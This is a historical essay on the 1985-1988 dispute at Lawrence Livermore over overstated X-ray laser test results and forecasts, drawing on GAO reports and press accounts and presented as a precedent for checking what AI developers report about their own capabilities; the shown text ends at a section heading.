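# The X-ray laser dispute at Livermore, 1985 to 1988, as a precedent for checking what AI developers report about their own capabilities

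## The laboratory, the X-ray laser and the people in the dispute

The X-ray laser dispute was a quarrel among senior scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, over what they and their colleagues had told the US government about a proposed weapon. Livermore is one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of weapons design there, resigned from that post in October 1985. He said that two colleagues, Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, had given senior officials "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" accounts of the X-ray laser, and that the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, had kept him from sending corrections. The charge became public two years later, and a congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, to investigate. GAO's report, *Strategic Defense Initiative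 Program* (1988), is the fullest official account of the affair available to the public, and people still disagree about its verdict.

### What the weapon was for

The proposed weapon would use a nuclear explosion in space to power many X-ray beams at once, each meant to destroy a different Soviet missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. In *The History of the X-ray Laser*, the science writer Jeff Hecht traces the idea to the early 1970s, when Congress asked the weapons laboratories whether they could do anything with nuclear explosives besides design warheads.

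Part of the X-ray laser's appeal was economic, as Thomas Ramos, a physicist who joined the programme in 1981, explained in an oral history interview with David Zierler (*Thomas Ramos*, 2021). An earlier American interceptor, Spartan, could stop only one missile at a time, so the Soviet Union could defeat it by building missiles faster than the United States could afford to answer them. If one device could destroy dozens, defence would become cheaper than attack. Ramos also recalled that he and his colleagues had calculated warning times and saw no way to respond soon enough to a missile fired from a submarine just off the American coast.

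President Reagan announced his missile defence research programme on 23 March 1983. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". Teller pressed to put the X-ray laser at its centre. According to Hecht, Reagan supported the research but resisted the push to deploy new nuclear weapons in space.

The X-ray laser also mattered to SDI because a Soviet one could threaten American satellites and any defences in orbit, whether or not the United States wanted one of its own. The final design of the whole system might therefore depend on whether such a weapon was feasible. The Department of Energy told Congress that it could judge the potential of Soviet work only by doing the research itself, an answer that GAO reviewed in an earlier report, *SDI Program* (1986). An over-optimistic account of the research could therefore mislead officials about the Soviet threat as well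 as about what the United States could build.

The main measure of progress was brightness, the power a beam delivers per unit of solid angle (roughly, how much power it concentrates in a narrow cone). Livermore's first concept, Excalibur, had a set brightness goal. In early to mid-1984, theoretical calculations led to a second concept, Super-Excalibur, with a much higher goal. At the end of that year, Super-Excalibur was still mainly theoretical. Work had begun on some possible components, but GAO found that there had been no nuclear test of the concept. The public version of GAO's report omits the brightness figures.

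### Why so few people could check

Only a nuclear explosion could supply the energy the weapon needed, so a full experiment meant setting off a bomb underground at the Nevada test site. Livermore officials told GAO that they foresaw no tests in the atmosphere or in space, where the weapon would have had to work. The laboratory had a separate, non-military X-ray laser project powered by large conventional lasers. Those lasers could fire several times a day, and researchers could reuse the instruments.

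By Hecht's account, the bomb-driven programme's first dedicated test succeeded in November 1980. The sensors failed in the next test, in March 1983, and the second success came that December. For those three years, the only experimental evidence for the weapon was one successful shot. Teller wrote the first of the disputed letters six days after the second success. Measurement was hard even when the sensors survived, because the instruments had to record an extremely brief and intense pulse close to a nuclear explosion, and the pulse itself disturbed them.

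Secrecy further limited who could check the claims. Ramos told Zierler that even the fact that an X-ray laser test had taken place was secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) reports that when reporters asked Woodruff which statements he objected to, he replied that they would never know, because the information was "legitimately classified". In practice, the rule did not bind everyone equally. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, a reporter describes running into Teller at San Jose airport in April 1985. Teller was eager to talk about an underground test held two weeks earlier and implied that it had gone well. A scientist without a security clearance could hear good news like this but had no data to check it against.

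### Who ran Livermore, and who paid

The University of California managed Livermore under a contract with the Department of Energy, which supplied most of the money. The department ran the X-ray laser programme on behalf of the Pentagon's SDI office, so officials there were several organisational steps removed from the people who had measured the laser's performance.

In early 1988 Livermore had about 8,000 staff and a yearly operating budget of $870 million, and SDI had at times accounted for up to a fifth of the budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab*. The newspaper put X-ray laser research at more than $70 million a year. The Energy Department treated the overall figure as secret, so no firm official total is available for the mid-1980s. GAO could publish only parts of it for 1986: $20 million from the SDI programme for Livermore's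 X-ray laser work, and a proposed $62 million more for three laboratories, most of it meant for Livermore.

The university also managed the other weapons design laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, under a separate contract. Livermore opened in 1952, after Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence persuaded President Truman that Los Alamos needed a rival, and the two laboratories had competed for projects and funds ever since. Ramos told Zierler of finding a secret Los Alamos document from the 1960s on which someone had written that no Livermore physicist was to see it. Los Alamos was one of the few places with both the expertise and the clearances to review Livermore's results, but as a rival, it also had reasons to find fault with them.

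The people involved also disagreed about how much the university did as manager, and several set out their views in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989). James Kane, the university's liaison to the laboratories, argued that an academic manager owed nothing to the federal authorities and could shield technical opinion from political pressure. José Fulco, a physicist on the university's Santa Barbara campus, thought the administration did little as manager beyond appointing the directors and exercising some control over scientific quality. He cited a 1978 review by a university committee, which had found the university's involvement in the life of the laboratories "barely discernible".

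### The people

Roy Woodruff was Livermore's associate director for nuclear design from 1980, and for defence systems from February 1984 until he resigned. Colleagues ranked the second post just below the director's. He oversaw the X-ray laser programme in both jobs, and the Los Angeles Times described him as a strong and optimistic advocate of the weapon.

Edward Teller had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the laboratory. He had formally retired in 1975 and held no managerial post. Ramos recalled that Teller stood outside the chain of command but could go straight to the director, who took him seriously. Teller also had a long personal relationship with Reagan. His reputation outlasted the dispute, and in July 1988 the Energy Secretary, John Herrington, called him a "national asset", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not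 to Disagree in Public*.

Lowell Wood was Teller's protégé and led a small team of physicists known as O Group. He and his colleague George Chapline had first thought of driving an X-ray laser with a bomb, and Wood became one of the idea's chief advocates in Washington.

Roger Batzel directed Livermore from 1971 until he retired in 1988. George Miller was Woodruff's deputy and later succeeded him. Miller agreed with Woodruff that the laser was not ready for engineering, but he also gave the Energy Department a briefing that included a claim much like one of Wood's.

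George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, received the first of the disputed letters. He was a physicist who had led the physics division at Los Alamos, and Batzel later relied on that background to argue that Keyworth would not misread Teller. That argument was harder to apply to the other main recipients, who were not physicists: Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator; Robert McFarlane, the National Security Advisor; and William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence.

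### Two channels to Washington

Woodruff distinguished two channels through which these officials heard about the laser. The official channel consisted of statements by the laboratory's management and the X-ray laser programme. The other consisted of what Teller and Wood told officials directly. GAO adopted this distinction and based its inquiry on comparing the two channels, counting Woodruff's own statements as part of the official one.

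The channels were less separate than their names suggest. Tom Weaver led the X-ray laser programme and so spoke in the official channel, but Ramos remembered him as Wood's deputy. Outsiders also had trouble telling the channels apart. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times asked a university spokesman whether Teller and Wood had spoken for themselves or for the laboratory, and he did not know. He did relay Batzel's position that Woodruff could say what he wanted as a scientist, but that only the director could speak for Livermore.

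Paul Brown, who led an arms control office at Livermore, thought a key issue was who had the right to speak for a programme that Woodruff ran. He described the fight over this in the American Physical Society newsletter. The technical disagreement and the argument about authority were mixed from the start, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

### Chronology

The order of events matters most for Teller's letters to Nitze and McFarlane. Some accounts place them after the spring 1985 test, but GAO dates both to December 1984.

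| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1980 | First successful test of a bomb-driven X-ray laser | Hecht |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the research that becomes SDI | Hecht |
| 26 March 1983 | Next test; the sensors fail | Hecht |
| 16 December 1983 | Second successful test | Hecht |
| 22 December 1983 | Teller writes to Keyworth | GAO |
| 28 December 1983 | Woodruff drafts a correction to Keyworth but does not send it | GAO |
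| 15 February 1984 | Woodruff meets Keyworth | GAO |
| 28 December 1984 | Teller writes to Nitze and McFarlane | GAO |
| 31 January 1985 | Woodruff drafts a correction to Nitze but does not send it | GAO |
| 7 February 1985 | Woodruff briefs Nitze in person | GAO |
| Spring 1985 | Underground test named Cottage | Los Angeles Times |
| 23 April 1985 | Wood briefs Casey | GAO |
| July 1985 | Livermore gives the SDI office revised test data | GAO |
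| 29 October 1985 | Woodruff leaves his post | Los Angeles Times |
| 28 December 1985 | Underground test named Goldstone | Hecht |
| 2 June 1986 | GAO issues its first report on the programme | GAO |
| 3 April 1987 | Woodruff files a grievance with the university | GAO |
| April and May 1987 | Two reviewers report to the Energy Department | GAO |
| 21 October 1987 | The press reports the grievance | Los Angeles Times |
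| 26 October 1987 | Representative George Brown asks GAO to investigate | GAO |
| 25 February 1988 | GAO gives Brown a secret briefing | GAO |
| 30 June 1988 | GAO issues its report, made public on 15 July | GAO |

### Self-reports and internal technical dissent

A self-report is a developer's own account, to government or the public, of what its technology can do now or will do soon. What Livermore reported through its official channel was clearly self-reporting. Teller's letters are harder to classify, since he held no management position and could claim to write as an individual. But he wrote from inside an institution whose funding depended partly on the laser's prospects, and an official deciding about money or arms control might reasonably have read his letters as the laboratory's own account.

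Internal technical dissent is disagreement with such an account, on technical grounds, by people who work for the developer. It need not involve opposition to the technology. Woodruff wanted the X-ray laser programme to continue, but he disputed what others said it had achieved and how soon it would deliver. His support for the programme makes his criticism somewhat more credible, but he was not disinterested, because he also complained in his grievance that Teller and Wood had undercut his authority as a manager.

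Governments are now in a similar position with artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable AI models run most of the tests on them, keep most of the results and tell governments what to expect next. This control of the evidence is a closer parallel than the one Ramos drew between the wilder promoters of SDI and those of AI in its early days. Officials can test some of the companies' models themselves, which they could never do with an X-ray laser. To judge forecasts and systems still inside the company, they depend largely on the developer's account and on whether staff who disagree with it can make themselves heard.

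## What the nuclear tests measured, and how an error came to light

Livermore's claims to Washington about the X-ray laser's performance all rested on instrument readings from a few underground nuclear tests. Twice between 1983 and 1987, physicists found that an apparent success came partly from how they had measured it.

### What the instruments recorded

In 1986 the Department of Energy gave Congress an unclassified account of the measurements, which GAO checked and printed in its first report on the programme. Four properties determined how well the laser performed: the beam's total power, its wavelength, how far it spread, and when the pulse began and how long it lasted. Spectrometers recorded the wavelength and strength of the laser's X-ray emission lines. An imaging instrument recorded the size of the beam. One other instrument recorded both the power and the timing, so a fault in it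 could affect the measurements of two of the four properties.

Brightness depends on both the beam's power and its spread. For a beam of power P in a narrow cone with half-angle θ, it is about P/(πθ²). A power reading ten times too high therefore makes the beam seem ten times brighter than it is. An error in the spread matters more because the angle is squared. If the power is right but the beam spreads twice as widely as physicists believe, its brightness is only a quarter of what they calculate. Brightness also depends on where it is measured, and GAO noted in 1988 that it would be lower at the target than at the laser.

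The error came from the instrument that measured the laser's power, as Patrick Coffey describes in his 2013 book *American Arsenal*. Physicists inferred the laser's output from how brightly a set of reflectors shone when the beam struck them, but the reflectors could also give off a signal when the bomb heated them. The instrument recorded the sum of the two, so anyone who took the whole signal for laser output would overstate the power. The experimenters could not separate the two because they had not calibrated the instrument by measuring how much signal the reflectors produced by themselves.

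The Energy Department instead blamed the laser pulse itself for disturbing the instrument. In that case there had been a laser, and only the quoted absolute power was in doubt. But if heat from the bomb produced the extra signal, some or even all of what the instrument recorded might have had nothing to do with a laser. The same fault could therefore lead some people to say that Livermore had overstated the power and others to say that it had not shown a laser at all.

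### The tests of 1983 to 1985

The test of 16 December 1983 repeated the experiment whose sensors had failed in March. Livermore concluded that the device had lased, meaning that it had amplified X-rays by the process that gives an ordinary laser its beam. Teller told Keyworth that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, which came largely from Livermore's computer models. Woodruff wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement". When results came close to the predictions, the laboratory's scientists concluded that they broadly understood the physics. GAO found no agreed figure, such as 80 per cent, at which a match counted as quantitative. It also did not name the three factors, so an outsider cannot tell whether power was one of them. If it was, the match was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a false signal in the reading could have hidden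 an error in the model.

Soon after the test, according to Coffey, George Maenchen circulated a memo at Livermore pointing out the missing calibration. Maenchen worked on the weapon himself, and a photograph caption in Ramos (2015), *Star Wars Research in the Cold War*, identifies him as group leader among the programme's physicists. According to a harsher reading, based on Robert Scheer's 1985 reporting in the Los Angeles Times and Rip Bulkeley and Graham Spinardi's 1986 book *Space Weapons*, the lack of calibration made the results of all the tests so far practically useless. That judgement is fair for the figures for absolute power but too sweeping for the colour of the beam, which Livermore measured with other instruments.

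Los Alamos made the first outside check on 2 August 1984, when it added an X-ray laser to one of its own underground tests and measured the output by different methods from Livermore's. The measurements suggested little or no lasing. Nigel Hey, who describes the test in his 2006 book *The Star Wars Enigma*, also reports that Paul Robinson of Los Alamos wrote a caustic letter to George Miller doubting that anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser. The test was the closest the programme came to an independent replication. But the public record does not show how similar the Los Alamos laser was to Livermore's, so the fault may have lain in that one device, and Los Alamos was a rival laboratory. The result fits the idea that Livermore's instrument was adding a signal of its own.

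Livermore's test of March 1985, named Cottage, produced the most spectacular claim. Unnamed researchers at the laboratory said that brightness had risen by a factor of a million, R. Jeffrey Smith reported in the journal *Science* that November. Teller hinted at this test when he met a Los Angeles Times reporter in San Jose airport, and the reporter later wrote that the secret rested on "false test results". Wood briefed the Director of Central Intelligence in April with figures that Livermore had not yet corrected.

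Over the following months, physicists at Los Alamos reviewed the results and saw the problem that Maenchen had described. They added the missing calibration to a test they were already preparing and found, Coffey writes, that the false signal was as bad as Maenchen had suggested. Livermore's own scientists found a separate fault, which Smith also reported. The explosion disturbed the lasing material before the pulse was over and spoiled the focus of the beam. In describing how the measurement error came to light, GAO credited Livermore scientists, whose analysis of the test data had raised questions about accuracy, and did not mention Los Alamos. The accounts are compatible, since people at both laboratories were examining the same readings.

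Two reviews followed, and the public knows of their conclusions mainly through Scheer. Livermore commissioned one from the physicist Joseph Nilsen, who reported on 27 June 1985 that the laser was not working as it should. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon and the Energy Department, met on 26 and 27 September and reached the same conclusion. Neither review is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers thought the device had failed to lase or only that it had produced too little power. That difference became important once the press took up the story.

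Livermore's non-military X-ray laser gives some idea of how quickly physicists could correct a reading when their experiments did not require a nuclear explosion. Hecht writes that the team first saw strong X-ray emission on 13 July 1984, but could not identify the wavelengths with its spectrometer. The researchers had expected 18.3 nanometres, but with a new spectrometer they measured 20.6 and 20.9 nanometres. By October they were describing the work at an open scientific meeting, alongside a Princeton physicist with a competing result. In the weapon programme, Maenchen's objection circulated for more than a year before anyone supplied the calibration.

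### Had Livermore made a laser at all?

The measurement problem became public on 12 November 1985, when the Los Angeles Times reported that scientists at Livermore and another weapons laboratory had found a design error in a key measuring device, and that classified reviews going back to August 1984 had cast doubt on the programme's earlier claims. A later article in the series, *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests*, reported that leading government scientists, many of them supporters of SDI's overall goals, doubted that their colleagues had ever produced "such a usable laser".

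Representatives Edward Markey and Bill Green asked GAO to look into these reports. GAO investigated from December 1985 to April 1986, mostly at Livermore. It also visited Los Alamos and Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, and spoke to members of JASON. In its June 1986 report, GAO agreed with the Energy Department that there was no "design flaw" as such, but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. It confirmed that calculations of absolute power in past tests had been inaccurate. GAO also interviewed everyone the November article had named as a reviewer or critic, and none of them questioned that lasing had occurred.

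The disagreement over a "design flaw" is largely about words. An instrument can work as designed and still give false readings if its surroundings affect it in a way its designers did not foresee. GAO confirmed the errors in absolute power, and so accepted the substance of what the newspaper had reported. It was less thorough about how many tests were affected. Markey and Green had asked whether the problem affected only the spring test or every test to date. The department's reply did not answer this, but GAO still found the reply consistent with the evidence.

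The disagreement about lasing is more serious, but it is also narrower than it looks. A scientist could doubt that Livermore had made a usable laser and still accept that it had made a feeble one. GAO's finding covered only the people named in one article, and GAO pointed out that they were programme participants or peer reviewers, not outside critics. Robinson's letter, if Hey reports it correctly, shows that at least one senior weapons scientist had doubts about lasing itself. The Energy Department went much further than GAO, claiming that every classified review had unanimously agreed that Livermore had demonstrated lasing. GAO gave no opinion on the answer containing this claim, because its review was limited and the department had used such all-inclusive terms, but said it knew of nothing that would lead it to doubt the answer.

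Later evidence suggests that there was a laser. Nilsen (2002), in *Reminiscing about the early years of the X-ray laser*, wrote that Livermore had demonstrated one with a nuclear explosion in the early 1980s. The name and laboratory suggest that he was the reviewer of June 1985, who had found that the weapon was not working. If so, he still believed that it had lased. Nilsen also cites a 1997 article in which Soviet weapons scientists reported driving X-ray lasers with nuclear explosions in 1987. Their success shows that the method can work, but does not confirm Livermore's 1983 readings. Nilsen was a Livermore employee when he wrote, and he gave no measurements from the American tests. Livermore probably did produce an X-ray laser and substantially overstated its power. Hecht also thinks that the programme can reasonably claim the first X-ray laser, but expects that the results may never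 be openly published.

### When the correction reached Washington

Accounts also conflict on how soon Livermore told its sponsors about the error. GAO found that laboratory officials briefed the SDI office on their results in June 1985, had to revise some of them because of the measurement inaccuracies, and presented the revised data at another briefing in July. But Scheer's sources told him that Miller briefed the office in July without mentioning the trouble with the instruments, and that some people were furious because he had used old charts that did not reflect the new findings.

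The two accounts cannot both be true of the same briefing. Scheer's sources may have been thinking of the June meeting, where the old charts would be expected if it took place before Nilsen reported on the 27th. Or Miller may have given more than one presentation in July. GAO named neither the speaker nor the day, and Scheer's sources were anonymous. GAO's version is somewhat more likely, because its auditors could read the programme's documents and interview its managers, while the newspaper could not publish the charts for others to check. GAO wrote again in 1988 that Livermore had modified the results in the summer of 1985, which supports the date of the correction but does not establish what Miller showed. GAO also did not trace whether the revised figures reached everyone who had heard the old ones.

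### The request to delay the December 1985 test

Livermore had scheduled its next test, the $30 million Goldstone, for December 1985. Press reports said that the laboratory could not finish the further adjustments needed for more accurate readings until six months after that. Markey, Green and 28 other members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, asking him to delay the test until his department had corrected the technical problems. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* quotes their complaint that "money is being wasted in a test that does not provide accurate data".

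The Pentagon refused to delay the test. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen's Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*, it argued that such research needed underground tests to apply the lessons of earlier experiments, and that the technical issues from the last test should be dealt with in the next one. Both sides had a point. Tests were so rare and expensive that it made little sense to use one on an instrument known to give misleading readings. But the fault had appeared under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, and only another explosion could fully show whether the changes had fixed it.

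Officials also felt pressure to keep to a schedule. The Fletcher Panel, which had advised the government on missile defence technology, wanted the programme's pace to be limited by technology rather than by budget. Defence and energy officials told GAO that they needed to speed up the work to give the SDI office data in time. Some later accounts say that Livermore turned down a new sensor proposed by Los Alamos because a delay would have "unfavorable political repercussions", and that the Goldstone test then measured at most a tenth of the predicted output. These accounts credit both details to Hecht, but his history contains neither, so the political motive remains unproven.

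GAO sided with the Pentagon. In April 1986 it reported to Markey and Green that Livermore had reconfigured some of the equipment, that physicists now understood the measurement uncertainties much better, and that there had been no need to delay the test. The auditors had the benefit of hindsight, because the test had taken place more than three months earlier. They gave their detailed assessment only in a classified briefing.

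Livermore carried out the test on 28 December. According to Hecht, it showed that the beam was less bright than people had thought. Robert Park's book *Voodoo Science* and a 2016 work by Spinardi raise the possibility that the device produced no laser output at all. The result partly vindicated the Pentagon, since the test produced a correction that hurt the programme's case. Six more months might still have been useful, because accounts of the result range from a dimmer beam to no beam, and a better instrument might have narrowed that range.

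### The focusing tests of 1986 and 1987

Livermore then tried to narrow the beam. Its test of 20 September 1986, named Labquark, seemed to show that the physicists had largely solved the focusing problem. A follow-up on 18 April 1987, named Delamar, showed that the beam had not narrowed in either test, Coffey writes, and that it was too wide to destroy targets at long range. Hecht also reports that the efforts to focus the beam failed.

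The laboratory's own next experiment exposed the error about seven months after the apparent success. This is how experimental science should work, and it is evidence that the programme did check itself. But during those seven months, an official who asked about focusing could have received an honest and encouraging answer that was wrong.

### The American Physical Society's panel

The most prominent outside review came from the American Physical Society, which set up a panel because scientists disagreed so widely about missile defence after Reagan's speech. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led it. The society and two private foundations paid for the study. No member came from Livermore or Los Alamos, though two came from Sandia. The panel had access to classified material. George Pake, who chaired a committee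 that reviewed the report, said that because of this access, the panel knew no existing secret information would overturn its basic conclusions.

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, prints the original proposal for the panel's study, which ruled out any evaluation of pumping by nuclear explosions as "an inherently classified subject". A sub-committee later reviewed progress on X-ray lasers anyway. It concluded that a bomb-driven X-ray laser had been demonstrated, but that nobody had proved it possible to make a militarily useful one. Scientists would have to validate many of the physical concepts before they could evaluate its use in missile defence.

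This conclusion is less independent than it looks, because its wording closely follows a remark by Miller of Livermore that Smith had quoted in *Science* in November 1985, in an article the panel cited. The panel may have borrowed a statement already in print because it could not publish its own without revealing secrets. Even so, a reader of the public report cannot tell how far the sub-committee tested Livermore's data and how far it repeated the laboratory's summary. For other lasers, Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that the leading type of chemical laser needed at least a hundred times more power, and that excimer lasers, which use excited gas molecules, needed pulses with at least ten thousand times more energy. Their summary gives no such figure for the X-ray laser. The panel also did not try to judge how well anyone was running the research, and it submitted its report two days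 after the Delamar test, too soon to take account of it.

Supporters of SDI attacked the study anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* reports a charge by Wood and Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, that the study contained technical errors of up to a factor of 100. An error that large could matter a good deal for the lasers whose shortfall the panel had quantified, but it has little bearing on the panel's conclusion that the basic physics of the X-ray laser was still uncertain.

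### Power and feasibility

With a properly calibrated instrument, physicists could measure how much power a device produced in a given test. To judge whether the weapon could be built, they also needed to know whether the power would grow as the design changed, whether the beam would stay narrow over thousands of kilometres, and whether many beams could be aimed at separate targets at once. Bloembergen and colleagues added that the atmosphere would confine the weapon to altitudes above about 80 kilometres, a limit that no underground measurement would have revealed. They also wrote that judgements about a complete directed-energy defence depended on information that, as far as they knew, did not yet exist, and they estimated that an informed decision would require at least a decade of intensive research. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist and critic of the programme, suggested in a letter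 to the New York Times that full development of the X-ray laser might take 100 or more further nuclear tests and another ten to twenty years.

Teller and Miller could therefore have agreed on every corrected reading and still disagreed about the weapon. Teller believed that Livermore had answered the basic scientific question once it made an X-ray laser, and that the rest was engineering. Miller thought much of the physics was still unresolved.

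## What officials were told, compared with the laboratory's own records

Officials would have depended on Livermore's scientists to tell them what to expect from the weapon even if the test readings had been perfect. Some of what the scientists told them survives on paper, as do the laboratory's own plans, memos and presentations on the same subject. GAO asked Woodruff which statements by Teller and Wood he objected to, and he named ten. It then searched Livermore's files from 1981 to 1987 for what the laboratory had said through its official channel on the same points.

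The public version of the comparison is hard to use because GAO replaced classified dates and quantities with general phrases such as "in the foreseeable future". It used that phrase for dates in one of Teller's letters, one of Woodruff's letters and an official plan, so a reader cannot tell whether the three dates were in the same year or several years apart.

### The ten statements

Woodruff had complained of statements that were both "overly optimistic" and "technically incorrect". The Los Angeles Times reported in 1987 that James Kane, who looked into the complaint for the university, considered it "a valid difference of opinion". Both descriptions fit some of the ten statements.

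Three of the ten statements reported measured results, one gave Teller's opinion that the programme was ready to move on to engineering, and six forecast what the laser would be able to do, or when. A report of a measurement can be wrong when it is made, but a forecast, even if too hopeful, is hard to call incorrect at that point unless it breaks a law of physics. Only two of the ten gave a date, although an anonymous Livermore source suggested to the newspaper that the quarrel might be about how long development would take.

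| Recipient and kind | Claim | Woodruff's objection | Official channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyworth (result) | Three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was "solid qualitative" | Woodruff's memo of January 1984: "excellent quantitative agreement" for two factors, "solid qualitative agreement" for the third |
| Keyworth (readiness) | The programme was ready for engineering | Critical physics experiments had to come first | GAO cites no similar statement; Miller sided with Woodruff |
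| Nitze (forecast) | Livermore expected to reach Excalibur's brightness in the foreseeable future | Not this century at current funding | Estimates of 1982, 1983 and 1984 generally supported Teller's date |
| McFarlane (forecast) | With moderate support and considerable luck, Super-Excalibur might be achievable "in principle" within a few years | Teller made an evolving concept sound almost real | GAO found no official date |
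| McFarlane (forecast) | Calculations indicated that more precisely directed beams would bring a "seemingly impossible" enhancement | The same | Officials mentioned the brightness goal shortly after Teller's letters |
| Nitze (forecast) | The laser's military effectiveness might reach the Super-Excalibur level | Livermore lacked the understanding and data to put numbers on this | The same |
| Nitze (forecast) | One module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all Soviet land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | GAO did not search the records; Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim |
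| Casey (forecast) | The laser could have up to a stated number of independently aimable beams | Wood was "selling Super-Excalibur" | Miller used similar wording to the Energy Department earlier that month |
| Casey (result) | Tests had produced a stated amount of laser energy | They had not | The laboratory believed they had, until it corrected its data |
| Casey (result) | Tests had reached a stated "intrinsic energy conversion efficiency" | They had not, and the term applied to a single beam | The same |

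The order of these statements matters as well as their wording. The date for Excalibur and the number of beams are the only cases in which GAO cites an official statement older than the one Woodruff disputed. Wood's two measured figures also came from data the laboratory already had. But Woodruff wrote his January memo three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, and Super-Excalibur's brightness goal appeared in the official channel shortly after Teller wrote to Nitze and McFarlane about it. Similar wording in these later statements might mean that Teller expressed a view the laboratory already held, or that the laboratory followed his lead. Woodruff wrote in February 1985 that people at Livermore had been discussing Super-Excalibur for quite some time, so the idea was not new, but Teller may have been the first to present it to senior officials.

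### Measured results

Records are most useful for checking reports of results, because they show whether the laboratory had a particular figure on a given day. For the letter to Keyworth, the records mostly counted against Woodruff.

On 28 December 1983, six days after Teller wrote, Woodruff drafted a letter to "mitigate" what he considered Teller's "premature conclusions". He wanted to soften Teller's phrase about the agreement with predictions, and to say that many physics questions were still open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Batzel preferred that he not send it. On 13 January Woodruff distributed a memo on the state of the programme to Keyworth and to officials in the Energy and Defense Departments. It described two of the three results as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is if anything stronger than Teller's phrase, and the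 third as in "solid qualitative agreement".

GAO does not explain the change. Woodruff may have seen further analysis in the sixteen days between the two documents, or he may have cared less about the phrase than about the letter's overall impression. There was no agreed threshold for a quantitative match, so he and Teller could have been describing the same numbers. His objection to the wording holds up for one of the three factors. The memo is consistent with his draft on the larger point, because he wrote that the programme needed more data and experiments before anyone could determine whether an X-ray laser weapon was feasible. Keyworth therefore had part of the correction in writing within about three weeks of Teller's letter.

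Wood's figures for Casey contained a more ordinary kind of error. He said that nuclear tests had achieved five conditions, and Woodruff disputed two of them, the laser energy and the conversion efficiency. Woodruff added that the efficiency figure described one beam, not a whole weapon, so even a correct figure would not have meant that a weapon was possible. Tom Weaver, the programme leader at the time, told GAO that the laboratory thought it had achieved both conditions, based on the uncorrected test results. Most of the scientists GAO interviewed considered the energy claim technically correct, given the uncorrected data and if the energy was measured at the laser rather than at the target. Some of them still thought that people could misunderstand Wood's statements.

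Livermore had tried to measure the energy and had got it wrong, so Kane's phrase "difference of opinion" does not fit this case. But there is no evidence here that Wood misrepresented what his laboratory believed. In answers that GAO reviewed in 1986, the Energy Department said that Livermore's staff had always used the most current and accurate information available. Wood could have met that standard in April 1985 and still given the Director of Central Intelligence figures that were too high. An auditor can compare a briefing with the laboratory's records to find out whether the speaker reported the laboratory's view faithfully, but someone also has to check the instrument to find out whether that view was true.

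It is also unclear when Woodruff came to doubt the two figures. He drafted his letters to Keyworth and Nitze within weeks of Teller's, but GAO cites no document from the spring of 1985 in which he disputed Wood's numbers. He told the auditors that he had shared his views with most of the officials who received copies of the briefing, but GAO does not say when. He already knew about the correction when he listed his objections for GAO.

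### "Ready for engineering"

GAO cites nothing in the official channel equivalent to Teller's judgement that the laser was ready for engineering. In his unsent letter to Keyworth, Woodruff wrote that physicists first had to carry out experiments on scaling (how the laser's performance would change with its design) and characterisation (how it behaved in detail). They then had to assess whether a weapon was feasible before the programme would be ready for engineering. Miller agreed with Woodruff, and told GAO about four years after Teller's letter that the laser was still not ready.

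Teller defined "engineering" to include everything after the demonstration of lasing. By that definition, the programme was ready for engineering as soon as a test had succeeded, and Keyworth could learn nothing from the phrase except that lasing had been demonstrated. But a budget official would more naturally take it to mean that the remaining work was fairly predictable, which Woodruff and Miller denied. The scientists whom GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements to Keyworth were accurate, so he may have had some support at Livermore. However, the people responsible for the programme do not seem to have made the same claim, and Woodruff's January memo suggests that he disagreed with it, since he called for more experiments before anyone judged feasibility.

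### The date for Excalibur

Teller had not invented his forecast for Excalibur. In June 1982, Weaver gave a White House advisory panel an estimated date for reaching Excalibur's brightness goal. When he and Woodruff attended a similar meeting in February 1983, the date had slipped by a few years but was still within the period that Teller later gave Nitze. In May 1984, Livermore sent the Energy Department a plan, prepared with staff from Los Alamos and Sandia, that also put Excalibur in the foreseeable future. However, the slip of a few years in eight months is a reason not to put much trust in any of these dates.

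Woodruff's second unsent letter, addressed to Nitze and dated 31 January 1985, helps explain why he objected to a forecast so close to his own laboratory's. He wrote that Livermore could not reach Excalibur's brightness in the twentieth century at current funding, but could do so in the foreseeable future with about $150 million more a year for several years. He added that a full weapon system would then take still more years and several billion dollars. The $150 million was roughly twice the Los Angeles Times's later figure for a year of X-ray laser research.

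Woodruff and Teller may therefore have had much the same date in mind, but Woodruff stated the condition attached to it and Teller, in the sentence that GAO quotes, did not. The condition was crucial for an arms negotiator. Without it, Nitze would have expected a powerful laser fairly soon, and would not have known that it would come after 2000 unless the government found a great deal more money.

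The official estimates also assumed budgets and support that GAO says "never materialized". GAO still counted the estimates as generally supporting Teller's date, which is fair if one compares only the dates. But without that funding and support, the estimates were never tested, and Excalibur's supporters could blame the budget if it was late. Woodruff's forecast had the same weakness. He was correcting Teller as a fellow advocate of Excalibur, and his letter to Nitze was partly a case for more money.

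### Super-Excalibur and the desk-sized weapon

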